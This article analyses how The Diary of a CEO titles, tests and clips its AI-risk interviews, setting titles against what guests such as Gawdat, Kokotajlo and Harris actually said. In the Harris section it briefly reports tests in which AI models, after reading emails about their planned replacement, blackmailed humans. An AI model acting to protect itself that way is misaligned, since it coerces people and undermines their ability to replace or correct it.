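# How The Diary of a CEO presents AI risk: titles, thumbnails, clips and Steven Bartlett's interviewing

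## The podcast, its host and his views on AI

The Diary of a CEO is an interview podcast that the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett started in September 2017. At first Bartlett drew on his own diary to talk about running a business, and his audience was around 40 people. His first guest, the head of a web design agency, appeared in the sixth episode. In 2020 the show began posting full video episodes on YouTube every week. Interviews usually run for one to two hours, and sometimes much longer. The show has expanded from business to many other subjects, including health, psychology, relationships, war, politics and AI. Its guests have included Michelle Obama, JD Vance and, in October 2026, Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

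The audience has grown so fast that figures a few months old are out of date. The channel had 21.3 million YouTube subscribers on 1 November 2026, according to a release from FlightStory, the company that produces the show, published as Podnews' *The Diary Of A CEO becomes the most-subscribed podcast* (2026). By 13 November it had 21.9 million, according to another release, Podnews' *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani becomes first podcast in the world* (2026), which announced that Shamani's show had just overtaken Bartlett's. Two years earlier, Steven Bartlett (2024) had reported a little over 8 million on his website. The channel began 2026 with about 14.2 million, so most of the increase came that year.

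Views rose even faster. FlightStory counted 1.03 billion between 1 January and 30 October 2026, against 399 million in the first ten months of 2025. These are the company's own figures from its YouTube account, and they cover every format, so a view of a clip under a minute long counts the same as a view of a two-hour interview. They are also slightly inconsistent. For its breakdown by language, the company used a total of 1.12 billion up to 31 October, about 87 million more for one extra day. The measurement firm Podscribe offers a more useful estimate of the reach of one episode. It put the average at about 4.4 million downloads and views in July 2026, the highest in its ranking.

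The show ranked second in the world on Spotify in 2026, behind The Joe Rogan Experience, and sixth in the United States, according to *Spotify Wrapped 2026 Results Revealed* (Stern, 2026). *Comedy surges in Spotify Wrapped* (Bennett, 2026) reported that it ranked first in the UK, ahead of Rogan. A separate YouTube channel, which carries only extracts, had 1.24 million subscribers and 992 videos in June 2025 (vidIQ, *The Diary Of A CEO Clips YouTube Channel Stats*).

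This growth can't be credited to AI interviews. The channel published 87 full episodes in the first ten months of 2026, about two a week, on subjects ranging from dementia to Iran. Nearly a quarter of its views in that period came through non-English audio tracks. The Zelenskyy interview passed 7 million views in ten days.

Most of these viewers first see an episode as a thumbnail in a column of other thumbnails. A thumbnail is a still image, usually with a few words on it, that represents the video on YouTube. The thumbnail, the title, the label that describes the guest and the written description make up the packaging, which is everything a viewer sees before pressing play. The click-through rate measures how often people click when they are shown the title and thumbnail. If YouTube shows them to 1,000 people and 50 click, the rate is 5%.

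### Steven Bartlett and FlightStory

Bartlett was born in Botswana in 1992, grew up in Plymouth and left university after one lecture. In 2014 he and Dominic McGregor founded Social Chain, a social media marketing company in Manchester, which both men left in 2020. Since 2021 he has been an investor on the BBC programme *Dragons' Den*. He founded FlightStory in 2023 as a production company with an investment fund alongside it. A holding company, Steven.com, now includes the podcast and his other media businesses.

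*Steven Bartlett started ‘The Diary of a CEO’ with a $100 microphone* (Sataua, 2026) reported Bartlett's forecast that the podcast would bring in about $60 million in revenue in 2026, out of about $90 million for the whole media company. The money comes from brand partnerships, products, subscriptions, memberships and events. Bartlett also said he had turned down a distribution deal that would have put 12 advertisements in each episode, four times the present number, and taken the show off YouTube.

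His background matters for the packaging because clients pay a social media agency to make people stop scrolling, which is also the purpose of a thumbnail. Bartlett himself connects the two businesses. In a live interview in September 2025, The Colin & Samir Show's *How Diary of a CEO became YouTube's #1 Show*, he argued that creators should care more about winning than about being right. According to a recap in The Publish Press, a newsletter for online creators, he defined winning as "adapting to what works" and said an early venture failed because he clung to his own vision of it. Social Chain came out of giving audiences what they wanted instead. A host who thinks this way will tend to choose titles by how viewers respond, and his team does test titles and thumbnails on viewers. That principle gives no way to judge whether the winning title describes the interview fairly.

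### The AI interviews

Two terms come up often in Bartlett's interviews about AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Many of his guests fear that companies will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and some think this could cause human extinction. Others worry about nearer-term problems, such as mass unemployment or the power of a few firms.

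The first big AI interview was with Mo Gawdat in June 2023, and the show labelled it an emergency episode. Two years later, the show returned to the subject and covered it heavily.

| Date | Guest | Background |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mo Gawdat | Former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects |
| June 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneer of neural networks and Nobel laureate, who left Google in 2023 |
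| August 2025 | Mo Gawdat | Second AI interview |
| September 2025 | Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist who argues that nobody can control superintelligence |
| November 2025 | Tristan Harris | Former Google design ethicist, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology |
| December 2025 | Stuart Russell | Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook |
| December 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Turing Award winner who turned to AI safety |
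| By 11 June 2026 | John Lennox | Oxford mathematician and Christian apologist |
| By 30 August 2026 | Ed Zitron | Technology critic who argues that AI is a financial bubble |

The dates for Lennox and Zitron are those of the press coverage, so the episodes may be some days older. Foley (2026), in *5 highlights from John Lennox on 'Diary of a CEO'*, described Lennox as warning about people who already treat AI as a substitute for God. The online publication BEYONDai covered the Zitron interview, which lasted nearly two and a half hours.

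The same run of interviews includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* forecast of a rapid path to superintelligence, and Eric Weinstein, a mathematician and podcaster. Bartlett has also hosted Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI, and the American investor Mark Cuban.

Hao and Zitron criticise the industry on quite different grounds from Hinton and Yampolskiy. Zitron doubts that the technology will earn back what companies spend on it. Hao's book is about labour, resources and concentrated power. Someone who watched all of these episodes would have heard both that AI may soon escape human control and that its makers are overselling it. But among the guests named here, those who warn of catastrophe or upheaval clearly outnumber those who think the industry's claims are inflated.

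The show also discusses AI in episodes on other subjects. On 2 November 2026 it released an interview with James Talarico, then the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The episode's chapter list on Apple Podcasts' *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett* has four consecutive headings, covering about 13 minutes, on AI regulation, billionaires' influence over it, self-driving cars and unemployment. A count of AI episodes by title would miss this one because its title is about corruption and poverty.

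### What Bartlett says about AI

Much of what Bartlett says about AI takes the form of questions to guests, and asking whether AI will end humanity does not assert that it will. In 2025, his spokesperson made the same distinction when answering criticism of an interview on an unrelated subject, saying that Bartlett does not adopt his guests' opinions and that the format does not exist to pass judgment on them.

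He has stepped out of that role at least once on AI risk. At the start of the June 2023 interview with Gawdat, he told listeners that this was probably the most important episode he had recorded. He said that some of it might upset them, but that he was publishing it anyway because he believed people had to start talking about where AI was heading to avoid a bad future. These remarks commit him to the view that the danger is serious enough to need public discussion, but not to any probability of extinction or to Gawdat's account of how things would go wrong.

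Beyond that, Bartlett's own views on extinction, jobs and regulation are hard to document. In the Talarico episode, for example, one chapter heading reads "Is AI Headed Toward 30% Unemployment?", and another refers to the three things Talarico would prioritise in regulating AI. The 30% figure could be Bartlett's own worry, an earlier guest's forecast or just a good way to start an argument, and the heading may not match what he said. It is fair to infer only that he thinks the question is worth discussing with a politician for several minutes.

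He is much more definite about AI in his own trade. In June 2025 *The Times* reported that he had warned YouTube over using creators' videos for AI. He has a lot at stake, because YouTube's owner, Google, also builds AI models, and his show's catalogue is the sort of material companies train them on.

He was using the technology himself by then. That summer he launched "100 CEOs with Steven Bartlett", an animated documentary series hosted by a clone of his voice. People of Color in Tech's *Steven Bartlett’s New Podcast Is Hosted By His AI Clone* (2025), drawing on reporting by Business Insider, explained that Bartlett writes the initial scripts and AI handles the rest of the production, with tools from Runway, ElevenLabs and Wondercraft. The show discloses its use of AI. This is consistent with his complaint to YouTube if he objects to other people using creators' work and not to AI-made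 programmes as such.

Bartlett went further in the September 2025 interview. He said that after nearly a year of testing, his team's AI-generated episodes held viewers as well as those with human hosts, and "You wouldn't be able to tell me which one was AI." He argued that people dismiss a new technology because it starts out worse than what they already have, when they should look at how fast it is improving and how much better it could still get. He expects AI to make podcasts cheaper and quicker to produce, and he thinks creators who ignore it risk disruption. The retention claim deserves some caution because it is his own report, without published numbers. Retention also covers only people who had already chosen to play an episode, so it doesn't show how many would choose an AI host in the first place.

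By November 2026 AI had moved from side projects into the main show. FlightStory used AI voice technology to release the Zelenskyy interview in more than 20 languages, although two human interpreters had worked on the recording. Bartlett called translating every episode "an incredible unlock".

The record from 2023 to 2026 shows Bartlett moving from warning about AI to increasingly depending on it, but it doesn't show that he became less worried. A person can believe without contradiction that AI is dangerous and that a media company has to use it, and many people who work in AI safety hold some version of both beliefs.

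### AI in his businesses and among his sponsors

Bartlett also sells AI tools. In October 2025 he and an engineer known as Rox Codes launched Flightcast, a platform for hosting and distributing video podcasts. Tubefilter's *Steven Bartlett co-founds a new video podcast distribution platform* (2025) noted that Rox Codes had worked for the YouTuber MrBeast and founded a company called Thumbnail Test, and that The Diary of a CEO had used Flightcast in beta for two years. Customers can use AI to produce transcripts, titles, descriptions, chapters and clips, according to Drop Media's *Steven Bartlett launches podcast hosting platform* (2025). Rox Codes presented the product as the tools that had built Bartlett's show, but the show may not use every feature, so this doesn't establish that AI writes its titles.

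Bartlett's views on AI are harder to infer from his investments. According to the World Economic Forum's undated biography, *Steven Bartlett*, he has backed more than 40 ventures through FlightStory. The fund's stated fields are blockchain, biotechnology, health, commerce, technology and space, which could include AI companies, though none is named. *The Times* reported in 2024 that critics found the fund's portfolio opaque. More recently, Cobb (2026) reported in *Creatorverse* that Bartlett wants to invest $400 million in the businesses of online creators.

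The show lists its sponsors under each episode. In spring 2026 they included Wispr Flow, an AI dictation tool, according to the Podcast Guru page *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*. In November 2026 at least two episodes carried an offer for "Grok Bot" with a link to xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk that makes the Grok chatbot. An AI developer was therefore paying to reach the audience that had heard Hinton and Yampolskiy. Bartlett told *Fortune* that he had personally approached the founders of about 70% of his podcast partners, but he did not say whether xAI was one of them.

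Sponsorship is a reason to check for influence, but it doesn't show that there was any. One of the Grok offers ran on 5 November, under an interview about Iran. Three days earlier, the show had released the Talarico interview, with a chapter headed "Should Billionaires Write the Rules for AI?" and a warning in the description against leaving AI to "profit-driven billionaires".

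## How titles, thumbnails and clips are made and tested

Two people who have worked on the show have explained how it makes and tests its packaging. Grace Andrews was marketing director when the channel was approaching 4 million subscribers, and Coconote's *Lecture on Podcast Marketing with Grace Andrews* is a transcript of her step-by-step account. Grace Miller, FlightStory's head of failure and experimentation, gave a more recent account to Barry (2026) in *How I Helped Grow Diary of a CEO to 14M Subscribers*. Andrews's account is more detailed, but the channel was much smaller then, and some of the process has probably changed.

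Both accounts centre on split tests, or A/B tests, in which a team shows different titles or thumbnails to different viewers at the same time and compares the results. Miller's job title, Head of Failure, comes from the number of tests the company wants. BusinessCloud reported that Bartlett told The Colin & Samir Show her main objective is to increase the rate of failure. He reasoned that a team that tries more things will fail more often but also learn faster. Miller expects about seven experiments in ten to have average results, two to fail and one to succeed. According to The CEO Magazine's *Seven counter-intuitive lessons from Grace Miller, Head of Failure*, each test now changes only one thing so that the team can tell what caused the result. Miller admitted that the company didn't work this way at first.

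### From research to release

Testing can begin before Bartlett records the interview. Andrews said that researchers drew up 20 or 30 topics for him to raise, and that the team had started turning these into thumbnails and running them as advertisements. The response to the advertisements helped decide which subjects he led with. She described this step in general terms, without reference to AI. If an advertisement about extinction does better than one about working conditions, Bartlett can spend more of the interview on extinction, and a title about extinction will then be accurate. Comparing the title with the interview would not reveal that testing had influenced both.

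When a guest says something compelling during a recording, Bartlett taps a trackpad glued to the underside of the table, and the software marks that line in a live transcript. Andrews said this saved hours in making the trailer. Bartlett told an audience in Sydney in 2024 that his team also ran the marked lines as Facebook advertisements and used the best performers as titles and thumbnails. B&T's *The Diary Of A CEO Host Steven Bartlett Reveals the “1% Move”* reported his claim that this lifted the advertisements' click-through rate from between 1% and 2% to 20%. That figure is for Facebook advertisements, so it can't be compared with the rate for a YouTube thumbnail.

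The producers then write 20 or 30 possible titles. Each has to meet four criteria on a spreadsheet before testing. Andrews did not list the criteria, so it is unclear whether accuracy is one of them. She did say a good title makes clear what problem the episode can solve, and that it should be broad enough to interest many people but specific enough that viewers feel they have to listen.

About a week before release, the team ran around 100 thumbnails as paid advertisements, using three of the subject's facial expressions with several variations of each. It compared how often people clicked on each thumbnail and how much each click cost. The advertisements also asked people to subscribe, so the test helped build an audience for the episode. The team seems to have kept testing at that scale. When the channel had more than 17 million subscribers, The CEO Magazine reported that the team had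 been known to test over 100 creative variations before an episode went live. For the launch of Bartlett's book, it tested more than 200 titles.

At the time Andrews spoke, the audio version came out at 6 a.m. and the video at 8 a.m. She called the first hour on YouTube instrumental to an episode's performance. About ten staff posted early figures in a company chat channel, compared the episode with the previous ten and discussed what to change if it ranked near the bottom. The team had also used TubeBuddy, an outside tool that took about 48 hours to compare thumbnails. The team had no fixed time for replacing a weak title.

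The team can also pay to promote an episode. An interview with the South African DJ Black Coffee was doing no better than average before the team paid to show its trailer to people in South Africa. Andrews said views then shot up. So a rise in views after a title change may have another cause, such as advertising.

Miller told Barry about another creator who copied the title and thumbnail of a Diary of a CEO episode. The original got a few million views and the copy got about a hundred. The title and thumbnail were clearly not enough on their own, but the comparison can't show how much they contributed, because the original also had a famous host and a huge channel.

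### What an exclamation mark is worth

Bartlett said that adding an exclamation mark to a title raised the click-through rate by 0.2%, and that changing thumbnails from green to red raised it by 1.4%. The Business Insider article that reports these figures, *'The Diary of a CEO' host Steven Bartlett explains*, does not make clear whether they are percentage points or relative changes.

The two readings give very different results. Suppose YouTube shows a video to a million viewers and 5% of them click, for 50,000 clicks. An increase of 0.2 percentage points raises the rate to 5.2% and adds 2,000 clicks, while a relative increase of 0.2% raises it to only 5.01% and adds 100.

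| Change | Extra clicks per million, if percentage points | Extra clicks per million, if relative |
|---|---|---|
| Exclamation mark (0.2%) | 2,000 | 100 |
| Green to red (1.4%) | 14,000 | 700 |

The two readings would require very different sample sizes. To tell two click-through rates apart at the usual 95% confidence level, a tester needs to show each version roughly 1.96² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d² times, where p is the rate and d is the difference. Telling 5.2% from 5% takes about 90,000 showings of each version, while telling 5.01% from 5% takes about 36 million, which would be a very large test for one punctuation mark. This favours reading the figures as percentage points. On that reading, though, a change of colour would have raised the rate from, say, 5% to 6.4%, which is 28% more clicks and a large effect for such a change.

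Bartlett gave no starting rate or sample size in the article, and when a company runs hundreds of tests and mentions only two of the winners, those results will sometimes be due to chance. He was also unlikely to face hard questions. He was speaking on the podcast *Hot Smart Rich* on 7 January 2026, a month after FlightStory had made a seven-figure investment in it, according to Net Influencer's *'Diary Of A CEO' Host Steven Bartlett Discusses 2026 Business Playbook*.

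### YouTube's test and the incentive to mislead

Miller was enthusiastic about YouTube's built-in testing tool because it uses YouTube's data and reports whether a result is statistically significant. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a creator uploads up to three titles, thumbnails or combinations of the two, and YouTube shows them to different viewers at the same time for up to two weeks. YouTube then shows everyone the version with the highest watch time, which is the total time viewers spend on the video. Often there is no clear winner, and the first version uploaded becomes the default. If the creator edits the title or thumbnail during a test, the test stops.

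Many outside tools pick the version with the most clicks. YouTube has said it chose watch time instead because creators who focus too much on clicks can end up with clickbait, which makes viewers leave early.

Judging titles by watch time instead of clicks can change which one wins. Suppose YouTube shows each of two titles to 1,000 people. The accurate title gets 50 clicks, and those viewers stay for 30 minutes on average, for a total of 1,500 minutes. The exaggerated title gets 80 clicks, but its viewers feel cheated and leave after 15 minutes on average, for a total of 1,200. It wins on clicks but loses on watch time. If its viewers stayed for 20 minutes, the total would be 1,600 and it would win on both.

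So the test penalises a title only if it drives enough viewers away, and a misleading title may not do that. Someone who clicks on a frightening claim about AI may become interested in something else during the two-hour episode and never notice that the guest didn't quite make the claim. The test also doesn't measure what people take from the title if they read it and scroll past, as more than 900 of every 1,000 do in this example.

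The order of the tests weakens the safeguard further. Advertisements that run before release can't measure watch time for the episode. If the team still cuts 100 candidates down to a few based on clicks and cost per click, YouTube's test only chooses among titles and thumbnails that have already done well on clicks. YouTube's *Thumbnail & title tips* also advises creators to look at click-through rates in the first 24 hours after release. Some critics argue that repeated testing pushes a show towards fear, as the founder of a business for online creators told Lee (2026) in *From credibility to clickbait*.

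### One interview under four titles

A single recording can be packaged in very different ways. A transcript site listed the October 2026 interview with Eric Weinstein under at least four titles, in which he was variously a "Renegade Intellectual", an "AI Extinction Risk Expert" and a "UFO Cover-Up Analyst".

The first of these labels promotes a personality, the second a warning from an authority on AI and the third a government secret. A viewer who saw all three without the name might expect three guests. The labels suit YouTube's test well because the company advises creators to avoid variants that are too similar. A long conversation that covers several subjects gives a team plenty of labels to choose from. The word "expert" is also a claim about Weinstein's standing, not just about what he discussed.

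YouTube's tool tests at most three titles at a time, so four titles can't all come from one test. The team may have run a second round or changed the title by hand, or one version may have come from another platform. The site also listed three titles for the interview with Mark Cuban, which could all have come from one test.

All of this depends on one transcript site's record. Andrews's comments about changing things after release make the record believable but do not confirm it. The record also does not show when each title ran, how many people saw it, which one won or why. One of the four might have been shown to a third of viewers for a few hours and then dropped. A screenshot of such a title is evidence of what the team was willing to publish, but not of what most of the audience saw.

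### How another AI channel does it

The nonprofit 80,000 Hours publishes AI in Context, a YouTube channel about advanced AI and its risks, and has described how the channel's team chooses thumbnails. The team makes dozens for each video and tests three against each other at launch. Someone checks the results almost continuously for the first few days. The test usually settles after about six hours, and the team then makes new versions that resemble the winner, or tries something quite different if nothing is working. It also changes titles, usually at a different time from thumbnails so that it can tell the effects apart.

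A nonprofit that wants people to take AI risk seriously also tests heavily and makes changes after launch, so these practices are not unique to Bartlett's show. It stops tests early when one thumbnail is clearly failing, without waiting for statistical significance, which avoids losing views but makes mistakes more likely. The lessons it reports are mostly about design: big text works, graphs do surprisingly well, and the host's face sometimes helps.

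The main difference is that Bartlett's team puts a great deal of money and effort into advertising before release, whereas 80,000 Hours tried this once and found that the results correlated poorly with performance on YouTube. It estimates that at least two thirds of its winning thumbnails were made after launch. One trial on a much smaller channel proves little about Bartlett's, but ad results might not match YouTube results because people scrolling through Facebook are a different audience from people choosing what to watch on YouTube.

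### Montages, Moments and short clips

An episode usually opens with a short montage of striking quotations from the interview, which the team calls the trailer and also uses as an advertisement. Andrews said it should open with a strong hook, set out a problem, hint at a solution and leave the viewer wanting more. Two people, one with a background in film, worked on trailers full time, and every trailer included some new experiment. The team tested trailer hooks for almost a year before one made a clear difference, according to The CEO Magazine. Miller has noticed that many viewers skip an opening trailer because they have already decided to watch.

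The show republishes extracts from earlier interviews as "Most Replayed Moments", each with its own title. One on AI safety came out on 22 May 2026, and another comes from the interview with Karen Hao. A listener who finds an extract first hears the guest's argument without the surrounding conversation.

The separate channel for extracts posts one a day, each 10 to 30 minutes long. The team once tried posting two a day, expecting twice the views. Miller told Barry that total views stayed flat, so the average clip got about half as many. She suspects that YouTube limits how many videos from one channel appear on a viewer's home page.

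Shorts, YouTube's vertical videos of up to three minutes, now go on the main channel. The team had kept them off it because it feared they would take viewers from full episodes, but found that views of full episodes did not fall after the move. A Short on the main channel can also link straight to the interview. Previously, according to Andrews, the team was not very interested in sending people from short clips to the full episode and treated the clips as worth watching in themselves.

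She says people decide in the first two or three seconds of a clip whether to keep watching, so an editor may move the most striking sentence from the middle to the start. The clip then needs its own beginning, middle and end. Some interviews produced 20 clips and others two. This editing can easily remove the conditions from a guest's forecast about AI, even when every word in the clip is genuine. YouTube's watch-time test, which is a limited check on misleading titles, does not cover Shorts.

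The team tried its stranger ideas on TikTok, where a ten-minute clip of the actor Maisie Williams in tears reached 7 million views within about a week. There is no comparable published figure for the AI clips. FlightStory's combined YouTube total does not separate people who watched an interview with Hinton or Yampolskiy from those who saw only a clip.

*YouTube Testing Everything* (Enns, 2026) discusses a new feature that extends YouTube's tests to whole videos, letting creators compare different versions. A show could use it to compare two opening montages for the same interview.

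## What the titles say and what the guests say

The table gives the titles of six AI episodes as they appeared in podcast listings. The YouTube titles may have differed at times, because the team tests and changes them there.

| Date | Start of title | Guest | Rest of title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2023 | EMERGENCY EPISODE: Ex-Google Officer | Mo Gawdat | Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI! |
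| 27 November 2025 | AI Expert: | Tristan Harris | We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes! We Need To Start Protesting! |
| 4 December 2025 | The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI: | Stuart Russell | 2030 Might Be The Point Of No Return! We've Been Lied To About AI! |
| 18 December 2025 | Creator of AI: | Yoshua Bengio | We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes! These Jobs Won't Exist in 24 Months! |
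| 1 June 2026 | Tech Whistleblower: | Mo Gawdat | You Only Have 3 Years Left Before This Hits! |
| 13 July 2026 | OpenAI Whistleblower | Daniel Kokotajlo | FINALLY Speaks: "AI Has A 70% Chance Of Going Horribly Wrong!" |

Every title has a guest label, which gives people who have never heard of the guest a reason to listen. Four titles contain a deadline. Three suggest that someone has withheld something, either through the claim that an insider is "finally" speaking or, in Russell's case, that the public has been lied to. Only Harris's title has a call to act.

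At least some of the deadlines' wording comes from the show. The Diary of a CEO's *Creator of AI* (2025), the interview with Bengio, came out three weeks after the Harris interview, and both titles contain the sentence "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes". Harris and Bengio could share the forecast, but they are unlikely to have phrased it in the same seven words. "Everything changes" also doesn't specify an event, so nobody will be able to check in late 2027 whether it came true.

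The Diary of a CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) has the most cautious forecast, that 2030 "might" be the point of no return. Its description of Russell is also nearly accurate, since he co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. The episode description is less careful and says the episode will explain why only a "nuclear-level AI catastrophe" will wake people up.

Four of these interviews are worth comparing more closely with their packaging. They are hand-picked, so they can't show how often the show's AI titles mislead.

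### Gawdat in 2023: "emergency" or "urgency"

Near the start of The Diary of a CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, Bartlett asks Gawdat whether the situation is an emergency. "I don't like the word," Gawdat replies. "It is an urgency." He wants people to respond quickly, but he thinks panic would repeat what happened with Covid and is probably the worst thing they could do. Later, after Gawdat proposes taxing AI-powered businesses at 98%, Bartlett says, "This sounds like an emergency." Gawdat compares the situation to a game of Tetris in which the player has just put a block in the wrong place and knows the game is about to end, though there are still minutes left to play.

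The Diary of a CEO released the 2023 interview as *EMERGENCY EPISODE*, using the host's word rather than the guest's. The label still reflects much of what Gawdat thinks. He calls AI a bigger challenge than climate change and says a point of no return is getting closer. He objects to the word "emergency" because of how people might react to it, not because he thinks the danger is small.

The title is more selective about which danger Gawdat means. He accepts that machines could turn on humanity, but says this is "not what I fear at all", because he expects mass job losses and other disruption much sooner. He also says a utopia is possible, and perhaps likely.

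"Finally Speaks Out" is wrong because Gawdat, who left Google in 2018, had already written a book about the dangers of AI, *Scary Smart*. Bartlett had been listening to the audiobook the night before, and the show's description linked to a page selling the book.

None of the five later titles in the table uses the word "emergency", but the deadlines serve much the same purpose by making the subject sound urgent.

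### Kokotajlo: what the 70% covers

The title and description of The Diary of a CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026) present a 70% figure in three different ways. According to the title, AI has a 70% chance of going "horribly wrong". According to the first sentence of the description, there is a 70% chance that AI "leads to human extinction". In a list of topics further down, Kokotajlo puts the odds of catastrophe "as high as 70%", which sounds more like the top of a range than a single estimate.

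These are different claims. Extinction is one way for things to go horribly wrong, but people could also survive under machines they no longer control, or under a few people who control the machines. In the opening montage, Kokotajlo mentions extinction as one possibility among several. If the 70% covers all these catastrophes, the chance of extinction has to be lower. For example, if extinction made up half of the 70%, its chance would be 35%.

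The 70% most likely covers catastrophe in general, which would make the title accurate about the number and the first sentence of the description wrong. The mistake is odd because a show would usually be tempted to exaggerate in the title.

The rest of the title is partly accurate. Kokotajlo can fairly be called a whistleblower. According to the description, he gave up $2 million rather than stay silent about OpenAI, and one chapter deals with a dispute over a non-disclosure agreement. But he had not really been waiting to speak, since the same description calls his earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, "widely-read".

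The title also leaves out his plan for avoiding the danger, though the description mentions it. His follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, sets out how the world could still handle superintelligence safely, and the second hour has chapters on a safe path, paying everyone a dividend from AI and finding purpose without a job.

### Gawdat in 2026: three years until what?

The title of The Diary of a CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026) doesn't make clear what "this" refers to. It is unlikely to be the arrival of AGI, because according to the description, Gawdat explains why AGI is already here. It doesn't obviously mean job losses either, because he expects 30% of jobs to disappear by 2027, well under three years away.

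The title also gives little idea of what worries Gawdat. He says in the interview that AI is not the enemy and that he fears the people directing it. The description makes the same point, but someone who sees only the title might imagine a danger that nobody is responsible for. This is the most misleading of the four titles, although it is too vague to be false.

He was already concerned about people in 2023, when he complained that those writing AI code had power without responsibility for what it would do to everyone else. He wanted governments to tax their companies to slow them down.

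His label did change, from "Ex-Google Officer" in 2023 to "Tech Whistleblower", though the description mentions no job at a large technology company since he left Google and no wrongdoing he exposed. Six weeks later the show used nearly the same label for Kokotajlo, whom it fit much better.

Gawdat's timetable is easier to defend than the title. In 2023 he said AI would transform the world by 2025 or 2026, and his new date is 2029. If he believes AGI has arrived, he presumably thinks his first forecast was about right and that the new deadline is for something else, though a cynic might say he has simply moved the date.

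### Harris: a mostly fair title

Toward the end of The Diary of a CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), Bartlett asks what he and his colleague Jack should do today. The next line is "I think we need to protest." It is unclear who says this, because the transcript mixes up Bartlett and Harris in places. A second transcript, from the transcription service Cockatoo, doesn't name the speakers, but it places the line at 2:01:32 and "I think it's gonna come to that" four seconds later, which sounds like one person agreeing with another. So the call to protest in the title is probably Bartlett's phrase, which Harris then accepted.

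The title is still a fair summary of Harris's position. He says change will take "a massive public movement" and asks people to vote only for politicians who treat AI as a top issue. He wants the major powers to negotiate an agreement, and laws on safety testing and on AI companions for children. He also insists throughout that a bad outcome is not inevitable, and a title about protest conveys that better than a deadline alone would.

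The title's two-year figure is more doubtful. Harris says it is "not clear how long it will take" to reach AGI, and that most people in the industry expect it in two to ten years. The title gives only the low end of that range. "AI Expert" is also generous for a man who made his name criticising social media and says he began to worry about AI only two or three years earlier. The team also used "expert" loosely when it retitled the Weinstein interview.

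The description of The Diary of a CEO's *AI Expert* (2025) warns that AI "will blackmail humans". In the interview, Harris explains that this happened in tests where AI models read a fictional company's emails about plans to replace them. But the exaggeration began with Harris, who says elsewhere, without qualification, that AI is already blackmailing people.

The call to act also promotes the show. Harris asks viewers to send the interview to the ten most powerful people they know. Bartlett then offers each viewer a personal link that counts how many people they have persuaded to watch, and he promises caps and diaries to those who spread the interview fastest. This scheme rewards viewers for attracting attention, although Harris began the interview by explaining how technology companies go wrong when they measure success that way.

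### How Bartlett questions his guests

Bartlett opens the 2023 interview by warning that it might upset people, then immediately asks listeners to subscribe. He tells them that the share of viewers who have not subscribed has fallen from 74% to 69% in two months and that his goal is 50%. His first question to Gawdat is why the subject matters to "the person that's just clicked on this podcast". He keeps that listener in mind for the rest of the conversation. When Gawdat talks about machine creativity, Bartlett brings up two AI-made songs in the voice of the rapper Drake, which he admits he loves. He also uses his phone to play a meditation in a cloned voice.

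Bartlett often plays the novice. "I'm going to be an idiot," he tells Gawdat, and asks what artificial intelligence is. He also asks Gawdat to explain who Geoffrey Hinton is and what "singularity" means, which makes a long technical conversation much easier to follow.

This approach works less well when the guest says something doubtful. Gawdat describes robot arms at Google that learned to pick up a yellow ball without being told how, and says this showed him "there is a sentience to them". Bartlett asks what the word means, then answers himself: "It means alive." Sentience usually means the capacity to feel or experience something, and few people think trees have it, although they are alive.

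Gawdat then argues that AI has free will and a deep level of consciousness, and that it probably feels emotions. He defines fear as the judgement that a future moment is less safe than the present one, and says machines can make that judgement. But a flood-forecasting program makes it too, and nobody supposes that the program is frightened, so his definition leaves out the feeling, which is the part in dispute. Bartlett responds that he wants to make the episode "super accessible for everybody". Later he wonders whether listeners will still need podcasters once there is "a sentient being" much smarter than he is, as if Gawdat had settled the question.

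Gawdat's numbers also go unchallenged. He says ChatGPT has an IQ of 155, against 160 for Einstein, and that GPT-4 is ten times smarter than the version before it. Another jump of that size, he says, would mean an IQ of 1,600, perhaps within months. But an IQ score only ranks a person against other people. The average is 100, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. A score of 155 is about 3.7 standard deviations above average, which about one person in 8,000 reaches. A score of 1,600 would be 100 standard deviations above average. There is nobody to compare that score with, so multiplying an IQ by ten is meaningless, however capable later models became.

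Bartlett restates the figures without questioning them. He suggests that the machines are already "smarter than 99.99% of the population", which is roughly what an IQ of 155 implies, and then that ChatGPT knows more than any human. Gawdat agrees with both and adds "a thousand times more". Moments later, Gawdat says ChatGPT is "actually not a very intelligent machine" because it just predicts the next word. Bartlett doesn't ask him to reconcile these claims. In 2026, the show advertised Gawdat's return by promising that AI could give people "a 400-point IQ boost".

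Bartlett does disagree with guests, sometimes in ways that make AI sound more powerful. When Gawdat says ChatGPT can't yet produce anything truly new, Bartlett replies that he asked it for a paradox nobody had stated before and couldn't find its answers online. That is weak evidence that the answers were original, but Gawdat agrees and says human ingenuity is itself an algorithm.

Bartlett's best challenge comes in the Harris interview, where he brings out the main weakness in Harris's proposal and gets a better answer as a result. Harris argues that countries could agree to limit AI because they once agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Bartlett responds with the example of global warming, where people understood the threat but "countries didn't change because the incentives were so high". Harris accepts the comparison and adds that AI brings military and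 scientific advantages as well as economic growth, so "it will be the hardest coordination challenge that we will ever face".

But that challenge, like Bartlett's question about whether slowing down would let China win, was about the remedy rather than the danger. A host can disagree plenty about remedies without challenging the guest's forecast. Bartlett does sometimes ask whether the danger is overstated. The Kokotajlo interview has a chapter called "Are AI Experts Overreacting or Sounding the Alarm?", but it lasts only about a minute and a half in a two-hour episode.

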